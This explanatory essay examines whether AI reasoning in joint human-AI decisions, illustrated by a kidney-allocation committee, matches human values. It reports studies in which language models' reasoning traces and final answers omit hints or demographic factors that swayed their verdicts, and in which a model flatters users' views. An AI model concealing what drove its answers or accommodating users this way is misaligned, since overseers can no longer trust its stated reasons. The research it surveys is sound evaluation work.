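# Human-AI Joint Decisions: Whether AI Reasoning Matches Human Values

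## What people and an AI share when they decide together

In a joint decision, people and artificial intelligence (AI) both contribute, whoever makes the final choice. A doctor who reads a scan with the help of a diagnostic program makes a joint decision, and so does someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job. Increasingly, the AI is a language model, a system that developers first train to continue text and then to answer in ways that people or other models rate well. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 million people use one such system, OpenAI's ChatGPT, every week, and that most of their messages ask for information or practical guidance. Older decision aids mostly gave a number or a label, whereas a language model gives an answer with reasons in ordinary language, which the user can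 question. This raises the question of whether its reasoning matches the values of the people responsible for the decision.

### The kidney case

A hospital committee has one donor kidney and two patients who could receive it. Patient A is younger, and her doctors expect the transplant to give her more years of life. Patient B has waited longer and has children who depend on him. His file also contains a note about past drinking. The committee consults a language model, which recommends Patient A on the grounds that she would gain more years.

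Researchers use dilemmas of almost this form. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several language models which of two patients should get a kidney, and compared the models' choices with those of human participants. In one experiment, the patients differed only in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers simplified the cases to isolate value judgements, not to test clinical policy. Real allocation involves further medical, logistical and legal constraints. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network designs the policies for matching kidneys to patients, so much of the moral argument there is about those policies.

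### Five things that can pass between the parties

The model's recommendation bundles together several things that the committee could accept or reject separately.

| What passes | Example from the kidney case | Can an outcome check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Patient A should receive the kidney | No, although outcomes bear on the forecasts behind it |
| Degree of confidence | The kidney will very probably still work in some years' time | Yes, over many cases |
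| Facts | Patient B has waited longer | Yes, through records or follow-up |
| Reasons | Patient A should receive it because she would gain more years | Only the factual part |
| Value weights | Years gained count for more than time spent waiting | No |

The outcome of a joint decision does not show whether the decision was right. Suppose Patient A receives the kidney and dies within the year. The committee learns that a forecast was wrong or that the patient was unlucky, but it never learns how Patient B would have fared. Even if it knew both futures, it would still have to decide how to weigh years of life against years of waiting. Confidence in a value judgment is also hard to check. When a model gives many transplants a 70% chance of success, a hospital can count whether about 70% of them succeed, but it has no comparable event to count when the model is "fairly sure" that Patient A ought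 to have the kidney.

Value weights are easy to confuse with forecasts because the two can be written in similar ways. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with which people could discuss graduate admissions. It separates the overall decision from the dimensions that bear on it, opinions about how much each dimension contributes, and the evidence for those opinions. One example of an opinion is that an applicant's academic excellence adds 50% to the chance of admission. Participants had to predict whether universities would make an offer, so this figure was a claim about how universities behave, and a record of offers could refute it. A committee member who thinks waiting time should count half as much as expected benefit is giving a value weight, not a prediction.

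The difference matters because people seem to need outcomes to learn how far to follow an AI. Jones and colleagues gave participants questions in science, logic and probability, each with a known answer, and had them discuss some with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the consistently helpful model far more than the consistently unhelpful one (67% against 21% of the time). Without that feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference, and participants adopted the helpful model's answer 38% of the time and the unhelpful model's answer 48% of the time. Participants in the first two experiments were psychology undergraduates, and models are not usually instructed to mislead. Still, the kidney committee is in a worse position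 than the group without feedback, whose questions at least had correct answers.

People can also make value weights explicit. In the simplest kind of scoring rule, a patient's total is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x records a fact about the patient, such as time spent waiting, and each w is that fact's weight. OPTN (2025) describes a similar plan for US kidneys, in which a points-based composite score would replace the existing system of sorting candidates into classes with hard boundaries. Minutes from OPTN (2023) show the kidney committee discussing its goals for each attribute and working with partners at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to fine-tune the weights. Here people and a computational system did exchange value weights, and anyone who disagreed could object to a specific weight.

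A person's moral judgements may not follow a fixed set of weights. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney. Some participants assigned points to patients, but ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules (age might count only above a certain point), which a simple weighted sum can't capture. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. A committee member may therefore have no settled weights to give the AI, and may form them partly in response to what it suggests.

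### The roles an AI can take

How much of this people share with the AI, and the AI with them, depends on the AI's role. When an AI advises one person, it makes a recommendation and the person decides. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a research review, uses the term "advisory AI" only for systems that leave the decision to the human.

With conventional tools, a person who agrees with only part of an AI's reasoning can only accept or reject the whole recommendation. Ma and colleagues designed their system to address this problem. The person and the AI each state a view on every dimension of the decision and discuss the points where they differ. Both may revise their views, and the person makes the final decision.

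A mediator works between the members of a group. On the kidney committee, it might collect each member's view, draft a statement that most members could accept, and revise it after objections. The members make the final decision by vote or consensus, although the mediator's wording affects what they vote on.

If the hospital delegated kidney allocation to a program, people would choose the system and its rules, and the program would then decide each case alone. *Advice from artificial intelligence* also describes an intermediate arrangement, in which the AI acts until a human overseer overrides it. How well this prevents mistakes depends on how likely the overseer is to notice them in time. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted cautious use with significant human oversight.

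### Where a language model's reasons come from

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The model produces both its verdict on the two patients and its reasons this way. If the verdict comes first, the reasons continue a text that already favours Patient A. Reasons that come first can influence the verdict, though the model might have reached the same verdict without them.

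The first round of training uses a very large body of text, in which people argue for many incompatible views about who deserves what. Further training narrows this range of views. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers to the same question. Developers fit a second model to predict which answers raters prefer, then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Khanna (2026), in *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, a short overview of value alignment in collective decisions, calls the method effective for steering models. But raters usually judge an answer as a whole, so a rater may prefer one that favours Patient A because of its position on age, its considerate tone, or its agreement with what the rater already thought. The model therefore acquires value weights indirectly, from whatever the raters rewarded, possibly without anyone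 having written them down. Later training can change these weights again. Dickerson and colleagues found that further training on a small set of human kidney decisions brought models' choices closer to those of the human participants.

The values that a model expresses also depend on the conversation. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. When the researchers put the decision directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 of 20 attempts. In the live conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers attribute the difference to the model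 accommodating the user's perspective. Consistent with this, their coding of the chats found that the model affirmed the advice-seeker's actions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Final donations did not differ significantly between the three groups. The study tested one model on one rather low-stakes choice, but it gives a committee reason to doubt that a model would state the same weights to somebody else as it states to the committee's chair.

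The committee may also see different kinds of reasons. Many current models write a reasoning trace before the answer. Developers often show users only a summary of the trace, which can omit a step that mattered. A model may also give a post-hoc explanation, which justifies the answer afterward, as when a committee member asks "Why not Patient B?" Suppose the trace discusses Patient B's past drinking at length, the summary mentions only years of life gained, and the post-hoc explanation cites age. A committee that saw only the summary and the explanation would not learn that the trace had discussed drinking. Even the full trace is model output, and it may not record everything in the computation that led to the verdict.

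### From the judge-advisor experiments to conversation

Psychologists' standard experiment on advice, the judge-advisor set-up, goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. One participant, the judge, gives a first answer, receives an advisor's answer, and then gives a final one. The change between the judge's two answers shows how much the advice influenced the judge. The advisor can also be a machine. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read an AI's prediction with an explanation and decided again.

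Engineers took up the subject because of accidents and waste. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it) and abuse (designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance). Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, use the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

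The two lines of work met in experiments on AI advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that these experiments surged around 2020 and typically used models that predict a label. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 asked for judgements in sequence, as judge-advisor experiments do, and 20 recruited novices. Experiments with language models, such as those by Maier and colleagues and Jones and colleagues, now replace the fixed piece of advice with a conversation.

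The older concepts only partly apply to the kidney committee. When the ship is off course, accepting wrong advice is clearly a failure. But a committee that follows the model on Patient A may have made no factual error and still have adopted value weights that it would have rejected if anyone had stated them.

### What to ask of the AI's reasons

A committee member who reads the case for Patient A should first ask whether the reasoning is sound, meaning that its factual premises are true and support the conclusion. The member can settle much of this with patient records and transplant statistics.

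An AI's stated reasons are faithful if they correctly report what produced its answer, but a close reading of them will not establish whether they do. When Jones and colleagues told participants the right answers, those who had dealt with the consistently unhelpful model recognised that it was often wrong. But on a seven-point scale they rated innocent error (5.7) about as likely an explanation as an instruction to argue for the wrong answer (5.9), which was the true cause. The committee would do better to remove the note about drinking from Patient B's file, run the case again, and see whether the verdict changes.

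The member should then ask whether the committee would weigh the considerations as the model did. Even if the model is right about the extra years and they did decide its answer, the committee may still think Patient B's time on the waiting list should have counted for more.

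## Plausible reasoning, faithful reasoning and sound reasoning

If a committee member finds the case for Patient A convincing, the reasoning is plausible to that reader. It is faithful only if it reflects what produced the model's answer, and sound only if its facts about the patients are correct and its logic is valid.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers who study explanations of language software often confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In one of their examples, one component of a system makes a prediction and another explains it after being trained on explanations that people wrote. The second component learns to write text that sounds like a human explanation, but nothing in its training ties that text to how the first component made the prediction. They worried that a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant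 will reoffend might mistake a convincing explanation for the program's actual grounds. Plausibility does not show that a prediction is correct either, since *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing regardless of whether the model was right.

In the kidney case, each property can occur without the other two.

| Only property present | Stated reason for choosing Patient A | Why the other two are absent |
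|---|---|---|
| Plausible | She would gain more years of life | Her records show that she would gain fewer, and her postcode decided the answer |
| Faithful | Her file came first | File order did decide the answer, but it doesn't support the choice and would convince nobody |
| Sound | A forty-step survival calculation, correct throughout, shows that she would gain more years | The members can't follow it and remain unpersuaded, and the verdict did not depend on it |

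The survival calculation supports giving Patient A the kidney only if years gained should decide who receives it. That premise is a value weight, so an argument can be sound in its facts and steps but still depend on a weight that the committee rejects.

Reasoning that is plausible and sound but unfaithful is the hardest combination to detect. Suppose the committee is persuaded that Patient A would gain more years, and every sentence it reads is true, but her postcode decided the AI's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

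They also warned against inferring that an explanation is faithful because it helps users make better decisions. They imagined software that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted content words, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the software reached those answers.

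### Changing one fact

Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the input. Suppose the hospital suspects that where patients live affects the model's verdicts. It makes two versions of Patient A's file that differ only in postcode, one from a wealthy suburb and one from a poor district. It submits each version with the same file for Patient B, then compares the verdicts and the reasons. If the model picks Patient A only when she lives in the suburb, and both sets of reasons discuss only years gained and time spent waiting, the postcode may have changed the verdict without appearing in the reasons.

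A single comparison is weak evidence, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The hospital might repeat the test with 500 pairs of patients and get the same decision with both postcodes in 460 of them. In 31 of the other 40 pairs, the patient whose file was altered gets the kidney only with the wealthy postcode, and in nine only with the poor one. If the changes were random, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. The net effect is (31 − 9)/500, or 4.4 percentage points in favour of the wealthy postcode. If the postcode appears in the model's stated reasons for only three of those 40 pairs, those reasons omit most of the effect.

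The test does not show that the influence was improper. A postcode might indicate travel time to the hospital, which could matter medically, and the committee would then want to see it among the reasons. An unchanged verdict also does not prove that the postcode had no weight, since it may have counted but not enough to change the outcome.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran tests of this kind on seven models that screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. They used a language model to suggest attributes that might matter and to write paired versions of each case. They looked for attributes that consistently shifted decisions in one direction but were cited in the reasoning traces in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

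In hiring, five of the seven models showed shifts towards female candidates that their reasoning didn't mention, and five showed such shifts towards candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. Most of the effects were between two and six percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants with a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

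Some of the paired versions may have differed in more than the intended attribute, although the researchers used a quality check that removed 42% of the candidate attributes. They use "bias" only for a systematic shift and leave open whether a given shift is unfair. Their rule for what counts as a mention is also generous, because it includes statements that an attribute is irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often brought up applicants' demographics and sometimes called them irrelevant to the loan. If the attribute did affect the decision, such a statement would be a false report of the model's reasons.

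### Planting a hint

Researchers can also create a known influence by adding a hint to the question. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added features that favoured a particular answer, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options in worked examples, or an answer attributed to an authority. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning contained no mention of them.

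Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models trained to write long reasoning traces in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They took multiple-choice questions from two academic tests and added one of six kinds of hint. Some hints appealed to an expert's opinion or to the model's own earlier answer, while others exposed the answer in the question's metadata or claimed to come from a stolen answer key. They then checked how often the trace acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. Young gives the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young also notes that traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long, careful-looking trace was not evidence of a complete one.

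Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. For each of 498 questions, he recorded the model's answer without a hint, then asked the question again once with each of the six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. He counted a hint as influential only if the answer changed to that option, which happened 10,276 times. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size only weakly predicted it.

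These percentages depend heavily on method. For DeepSeek-R1, Young obtained 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39%. He attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement. When he scored his data with a different procedure, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. In both studies, traces often omitted influences, but a hospital could not apply either study's rates to its own model.

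How often traces acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint: 79.4% for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim about the model's own previous answer. On the kidney committee, the nearest equivalent to the professor's opinion is a chair who tells the model that she leans towards Patient A before asking for its advice. The model might then agree with her and give only medical reasons.

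Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. By a rough keyword count, the traces mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answers about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, though a keyword count can't distinguish suppression from brevity. Either way, a committee that reads only the final answer will usually miss the hint's influence, even when the trace records it.

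*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can omit a hint and still be faithful. For instance, a trace could accurately report several steps that led to the answer but leave out the hint that influenced them. However, the omitted hint may be the part that matters to the committee.

Hint tests also become less informative as models get better at ignoring hints, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper quotes Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable dedicated evaluations of faithful reasoning. A model that ignores a planted hint may still be influenced by a postcode and leave the postcode out of its stated reasons.

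### Cutting or corrupting the trace

Reasons can also fail by citing considerations that didn't affect the verdict. Researchers test for this by altering the trace. They might keep only its first quarter, or change "Patient A would gain nine years" to "Patient A would gain two years", and have the model continue from there. If the verdict changes accordingly, the model was using that part of the trace; if it stays the same, the model may not have needed it. This test doesn't work on a post-hoc explanation, because the model gives its verdict before its reasons.

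Young reports that Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short the traces of Claude models, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them, and that the effect on the answers varied greatly with the task. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, applied the method to medical exam questions and also edited the questions. They tested 14 models, including three commercial ones whose traces they could not see. In one question, about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness in its trace and gave the same answer.

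The models with visible traces neither mentioned the new detail in the trace nor changed their answer after 72.9% of these meaningful edits to the question. Corrupting the trace or asking for an answer without step-by-step reasoning left accuracy about the same.

An unchanged answer was often reasonable, since two doctors reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. It is more worrying that the traces so often omitted the changed fact, although this may be harmless when the fact is irrelevant to the question. The models also still had the original question after the researchers corrupted the trace, so they could have worked out the answer again from the question. Most of the models were small, and their individual rates ranged from 26% to 96%. The result is a reason to test a hospital's model, but it doesn't estimate how that model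 will behave.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted one named concept at a time from the question and asked again. In a case about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when they deleted the heart defect but not when they deleted the facial abnormalities. Only 23.3% of the named concepts changed the answer when removed.

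That figure probably understates how many of the concepts mattered. If Patient A is younger, would gain more years and is a better tissue match, the model might still choose her if any one of these facts were removed, even though it used all three. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small study by Afolabi and colleagues with the same limitation. About 10% of the steps in a trace affected the answer when the researchers removed them individually, but removing several of the other steps together might also have changed it.

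Bolla and colleagues also found that deleting a concept changed the answer less often for models and questions with consistent answers, and they warn that consistency is a misleading sign of faithful reasoning. Chance may account for part of this pattern, because a model that often changes its answer to an unaltered question will also change it more often after any edit. Their comparison between models is easier to interpret. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they named overlapped by only 9% on average. If the kidney committee consulted two models and both chose Patient A, the committee could not assume that they did so for the same reasons.

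### Does a joint decision need faithful reasons?

These results matter to the committee only if it needs faithful reasons. The argument that it does can be set out in steps:

1. People in a joint decision ask for the AI's reasons in order to decide how far to rely on its verdict.
2. Reasons help with this only if they carry information about what produced the verdict.
3. Unfaithful reasons carry no such information.
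4. Therefore, unfaithful reasons are useless in a joint decision.

One objection is that a reader who can check an argument needs only soundness. Mathematicians accept a proof because its steps are valid, whether the author found it by insight or by luck. If the model claims that Patient A would gain more years, a committee member can confirm this from the records, decide that years gained should settle the matter, and choose Patient A for that reason, which is now the member's own. Even if the model favoured her because of her postcode, it has pointed the member to a true and relevant fact. The first premise is therefore too narrow, because people also consult an AI to learn what they should consider.

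The objection is weaker for a choice between patients than for a proof. A valid proof establishes its conclusion, and the same premises can't also prove the opposite unless they conflict. But each patient has a respectable case, so a model that favoured wealthy postcodes could argue for the patient from the wealthier one using only true statements. Checking each statement would not expose the bias. The committee would have to notice which considerations the model had left out or played down, and readers are poor at noticing omissions. In an experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), only 39% of participants flagged an error in moral reasoning from which the researchers had removed an important step.

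People also use an AI's reasons to predict what it will do in cases they will never check. If the hospital runs hundreds of cases through the model and the committee reviews twenty, a member who reads "years gained" in all twenty will expect the model to favour the patient with more to gain in the rest. If the model in fact decides close cases by postcode, that expectation will be wrong, and the member could not have learned this from the twenty arguments, even if they were all sound.

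Mayne and colleagues measured how well explanations serve this purpose. They gave a model a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and recorded its answer and explanation. A second model then had to predict the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers expressed the benefit as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

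If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, each model's average gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, but only by about two to four percentage points. This suggests that a model's explanation of its answer contains some information that an outsider could not infer from the answer alone.

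So the third premise is too strong, because an explanation can misreport part of what produced an answer and still help someone predict the next answer. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies what it explains and someone can nearly always find a case where it fails. They wanted to know when an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use.

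The individual results are less encouraging for the kidney committee than the averages are. The gain was 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. In those dilemmas, a model's answer sometimes contradicted the principle in its explanation of a near-identical case. Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The predictors were language models, so the study does not show that a committee member would benefit as much.

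The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its fourth step. Unfaithful reasons can still point to facts that people can check, but they are a poor basis for trusting the model with cases that nobody will review. The committee can partly make up for this by testing the model on altered files, as with the postcode, which reveals an influence whether or not the reasons mention it.

### Should anyone read a trace as a record?

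In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that people should stop treating reasoning traces as accounts of how a model reached its answer. Developers commonly train these models by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of what the trace contains. A trace may include "aha" or "wait a minute" because people write such phrases when they work through problems, and the phrases do not necessarily reflect a change in the model's computation.

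Their main evidence comes from small models trained on mazes, each paired with a record of how a standard search algorithm had solved it. Unlike ordinary prose, these records follow exact rules, so the researchers could check whether the models' own traces were valid. Whether a trace was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the record of a different maze. These models found correct paths about as often as before, and sometimes more often. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the trace helps the model, whether or not the trace makes sense as reasoning about the maze it is solving.

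The experiment shows that a trace can improve answers without being a meaningful account of them, but not that the traces of large language models are uninformative. Those models learn from human argument, while the maze models learned from search records, some of them deliberately mismatched. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. In Young's experiment, most traces acknowledged the hint that had changed the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may correspond to real reasoning, but think that the correspondence may be accidental and that users can't rely on it.

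They would rather have people verify the answer itself, and they have some reason to worry about people relying on the model's reasoning trace instead. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that traces made people more willing to accept a model's answers, right or wrong. Verification works well for a path through a maze, and a hospital can partly verify survival forecasts, but it cannot verify value weights this way.

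The committee is therefore better off using the trace as a source of leads. If the trace discusses Patient B's past drinking at length, the committee has good reason to test the case without the note, even though the passage may have had no effect. A trace that never mentions drinking is much weaker evidence that drinking played no part. The committee should still test the influences it would most object to, including any that no trace has mentioned.

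## What it means for an AI's reasoning to match human values

Altering a patient's file can reveal which facts affect a model's verdict, but the committee must still decide whether those facts deserve the weight the model gives them. An AI's reasoning is value-aligned if it gives considerations the weight that the people concerned give them, or would give them on reflection. This standard is demanding, and researchers often test for something easier, such as whether the AI and a group of people reach the same verdicts.

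### The same verdict

Suppose the committee gives each patient 1 point for every year of life the transplant would add and 1 point for every year spent waiting. The AI also gives 1 point per year gained, but only 0.2 points per year waited. The committee has never seen the AI's rule.

| Patient | Years gained | Years waited | Committee's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10.4 |
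| B | 6 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9.2 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7.2 |

The committee and the AI both choose A over B, but when choosing between C and D, the committee picks D and the AI picks C. If the committee had compared its verdicts with the AI's only on A and B, it would not have foreseen this disagreement.

Suppose one patient would gain g more years than the other, who has waited w years longer. The committee favours the longer-waiting patient when w is greater than g, but the AI does so only when 0.2w is greater than g, that is, when w is greater than 5g. The two rules disagree whenever w lies between g and 5g. For A and B, g is 4 and w is 3, so the rules agree. For C and D, g is 3 and w is 5, so they disagree. If one patient would gain more years and has also waited longer, the rules always agree. A hospital whose patients rarely differ much in waiting time could compare hundreds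 of verdicts without finding a disagreement, so matching past verdicts does not show that the AI and the committee share the same values.

Well-chosen cases are more informative. Anyone who gives 1 point per year gained will choose A over B if their weight on waiting is below about 1.33, so that choice reveals little. Choosing D over C requires a weight above 0.6. The committee chose A and D, so its weight is between 0.6 and 1.33, while the AI chose C, so its weight is below 0.6. These estimates assume that the committee and the AI simply add up weighted points, which many of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees did not do.

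An AI can also match people's verdicts by copying their mistakes. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare predicting moral judgements with predicting people's answers to arithmetic questions. A system that predicted those answers perfectly would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. Similarly, if tired committee members tend to favour whichever file they read first, an AI that predicts their verdicts perfectly will favour that file too.

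### The same spread of verdicts

People disagree about kidney cases, and comparing a model only with the majority verdict hides this. Across the 14 choices that Dickerson and colleagues took from an earlier study, human participants picked the less popular patient 17.31% of the time, while the models did so between 0.24% and 6.19% of the time. The models also rarely expressed indecision, even when the researchers let them choose a coin flip. A model could match the majority on every case without showing the committee that about one person in six would have chosen differently.

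A stricter standard is that the AI should make each choice as often as people do. If 80% of people would choose Patient A, the AI should choose her in about 80% of repeated runs. But a weighted coin would meet this standard without any reasoning about the patients. People who choose Patient B usually have a reason, whereas the AI's occasional choice of B may be noise.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, treat this kind of variation as a defect. They want an AI's verdicts to be decisive, because a system that splits its verdicts evenly treats identical cases in opposite ways. The disagreement is partly about what the AI is for. Researchers who use a model to simulate public opinion need its answers to vary as people's do. But a patient who is denied a donor kidney because of chance variation between runs of a program has a fair complaint, unless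 the hospital had openly chosen a lottery. An AI adviser can avoid the problem by making one recommendation and reporting how people's opinions divide.

### The same considerations, with similar weights

The committee could instead ask whether the AI counts the same facts and weighs them similarly. Testing one fact at a time will not show whether the weights are similar. The AI that gives 0.2 points per year waited still favours the longer-waiting of two otherwise identical patients, as the committee does. Its different weight can affect the choice only when waiting time favours one patient and another fact favours the other.

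Dickerson and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed with most human participants in favouring the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed. When the patients also differed in age and drinking, these models no longer matched the human choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer dependants even when nothing else differed.

Recognising a consideration is also a different ability from weighing it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) divides moral reasoning into identifying relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those that conflict, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. It reports that when leading models were asked to write marking schemes for moral analyses, they included 83% to 89% of the considerations in human-written schemes. This is good evidence that models can find considerations, but it doesn't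 show how well they weigh them.

Asking the AI for its weights helps less than it seems to, because stated weights, like stated reasons, may not be the ones that produced the verdict. Kilov and colleagues made weights explicit by having models and people divide 100 points among the features of a case. But if the AI tells the committee that a year of waiting counts as much as a year of life and then chooses C over D, it has not applied the weights it gave.

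Even an AI with exactly the committee's weights could add a factor that the committee would reject, such as 1.5 points for a wealthy postcode. If B has a wealthy postcode and A does not, B's score rises to 12.5, above A's 12.

### Verdicts that follow the relevant facts

To exclude the postcode, the committee must also require that the verdict respond only to morally relevant facts. Libert and colleagues call a system's mapping from situations to verdicts its policy. They call a policy coherent if its verdicts stay the same when nothing morally relevant changes and respond when something does. None of the nine models they tested met this condition across three simulated workplaces, and rewording alone shifted how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points.

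A relevant change may be too small to reverse the verdict, so Libert and colleagues test for monotonicity. This means that as one relevant quantity increases and everything else stays fixed, the verdict may switch once but should not switch back. In the kidney case, the committee could hold A's file fixed and lengthen B's wait. B overtakes A after waiting more than six years under the committee's rule, but only after more than 22 years under the AI's. Both rules pass the test, but their different switching points clearly show the difference in values.

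Testing for coherence therefore cannot replace comparing weights. A program that always gave the kidney to the richer patient could be perfectly coherent. Libert and colleagues accept this and describe their conditions as a minimum requirement for alignment, not a target.

The condition also depends on a prior value judgement about which facts are relevant. If removing the note about Patient B's drinking changes the verdict, members who think past drinking should count will consider that appropriate, while those who think it should not will consider it biased.

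### Reasons people would endorse on reflection

So far the standard has been the committee's own weights, but the committee might change them after more thought. Philosophers often describe moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, an idea associated with John Rawls. A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases, and revises whichever seem less secure until the two fit together.

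Suppose the committee notices that its rule gives D the kidney even though C would gain three more years of life than D. After discussion, it decides it had overvalued waiting time and lowers its weight to 0.5. C now scores 9.5 and D scores 9, so the committee agrees with the AI about this pair, but their weights still differ. If D had waited eight years, the committee would choose D by 10 to 9.5, while the AI would still choose C by 9.2 to 7.6.

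Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* draws on Rawls to describe coherence as gradually adjusting judgements to one another rather than strictly adhering to past ones. On this view, the committee's change of weight was not inconsistent, because it had a reason for the change. An AI that reversed its verdict because someone reworded the file would not have a good reason.

Reflective endorsement is the hardest standard to check. The committee has limited time for discussion, so nobody can observe what it would think after unlimited discussion, and an AI that takes part may influence what it concludes. *Limitations of Computational Morality* counts it as an advantage that reflective equilibrium requires no particular moral stance at the start, but this also means that two groups with different starting judgements could each reflect carefully and still disagree about C and D. People may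 also endorse a reason that had no part in producing the AI's verdict, so faithful reasoning is still needed.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas and colleagues (*Nature*, February 2026) distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, explains the distinction in UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service, where he teaches. A system performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. If one AI chooses Patient A because she would gain more years of life and another chooses her because her file came first, they perform equally well on that case, but only the first chose for a morally relevant reason. Competence in this sense does not make the AI responsible for its choice. *Anthropomorphism in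 the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats responsibility as a matter of moral agency.

Haas and colleagues identify three problems in testing for competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a good answer may only imitate moral reasoning, because the models' training text includes published moral test questions and commentary on the answers. They recommend using new questions on which a familiar-looking answer would be wrong.

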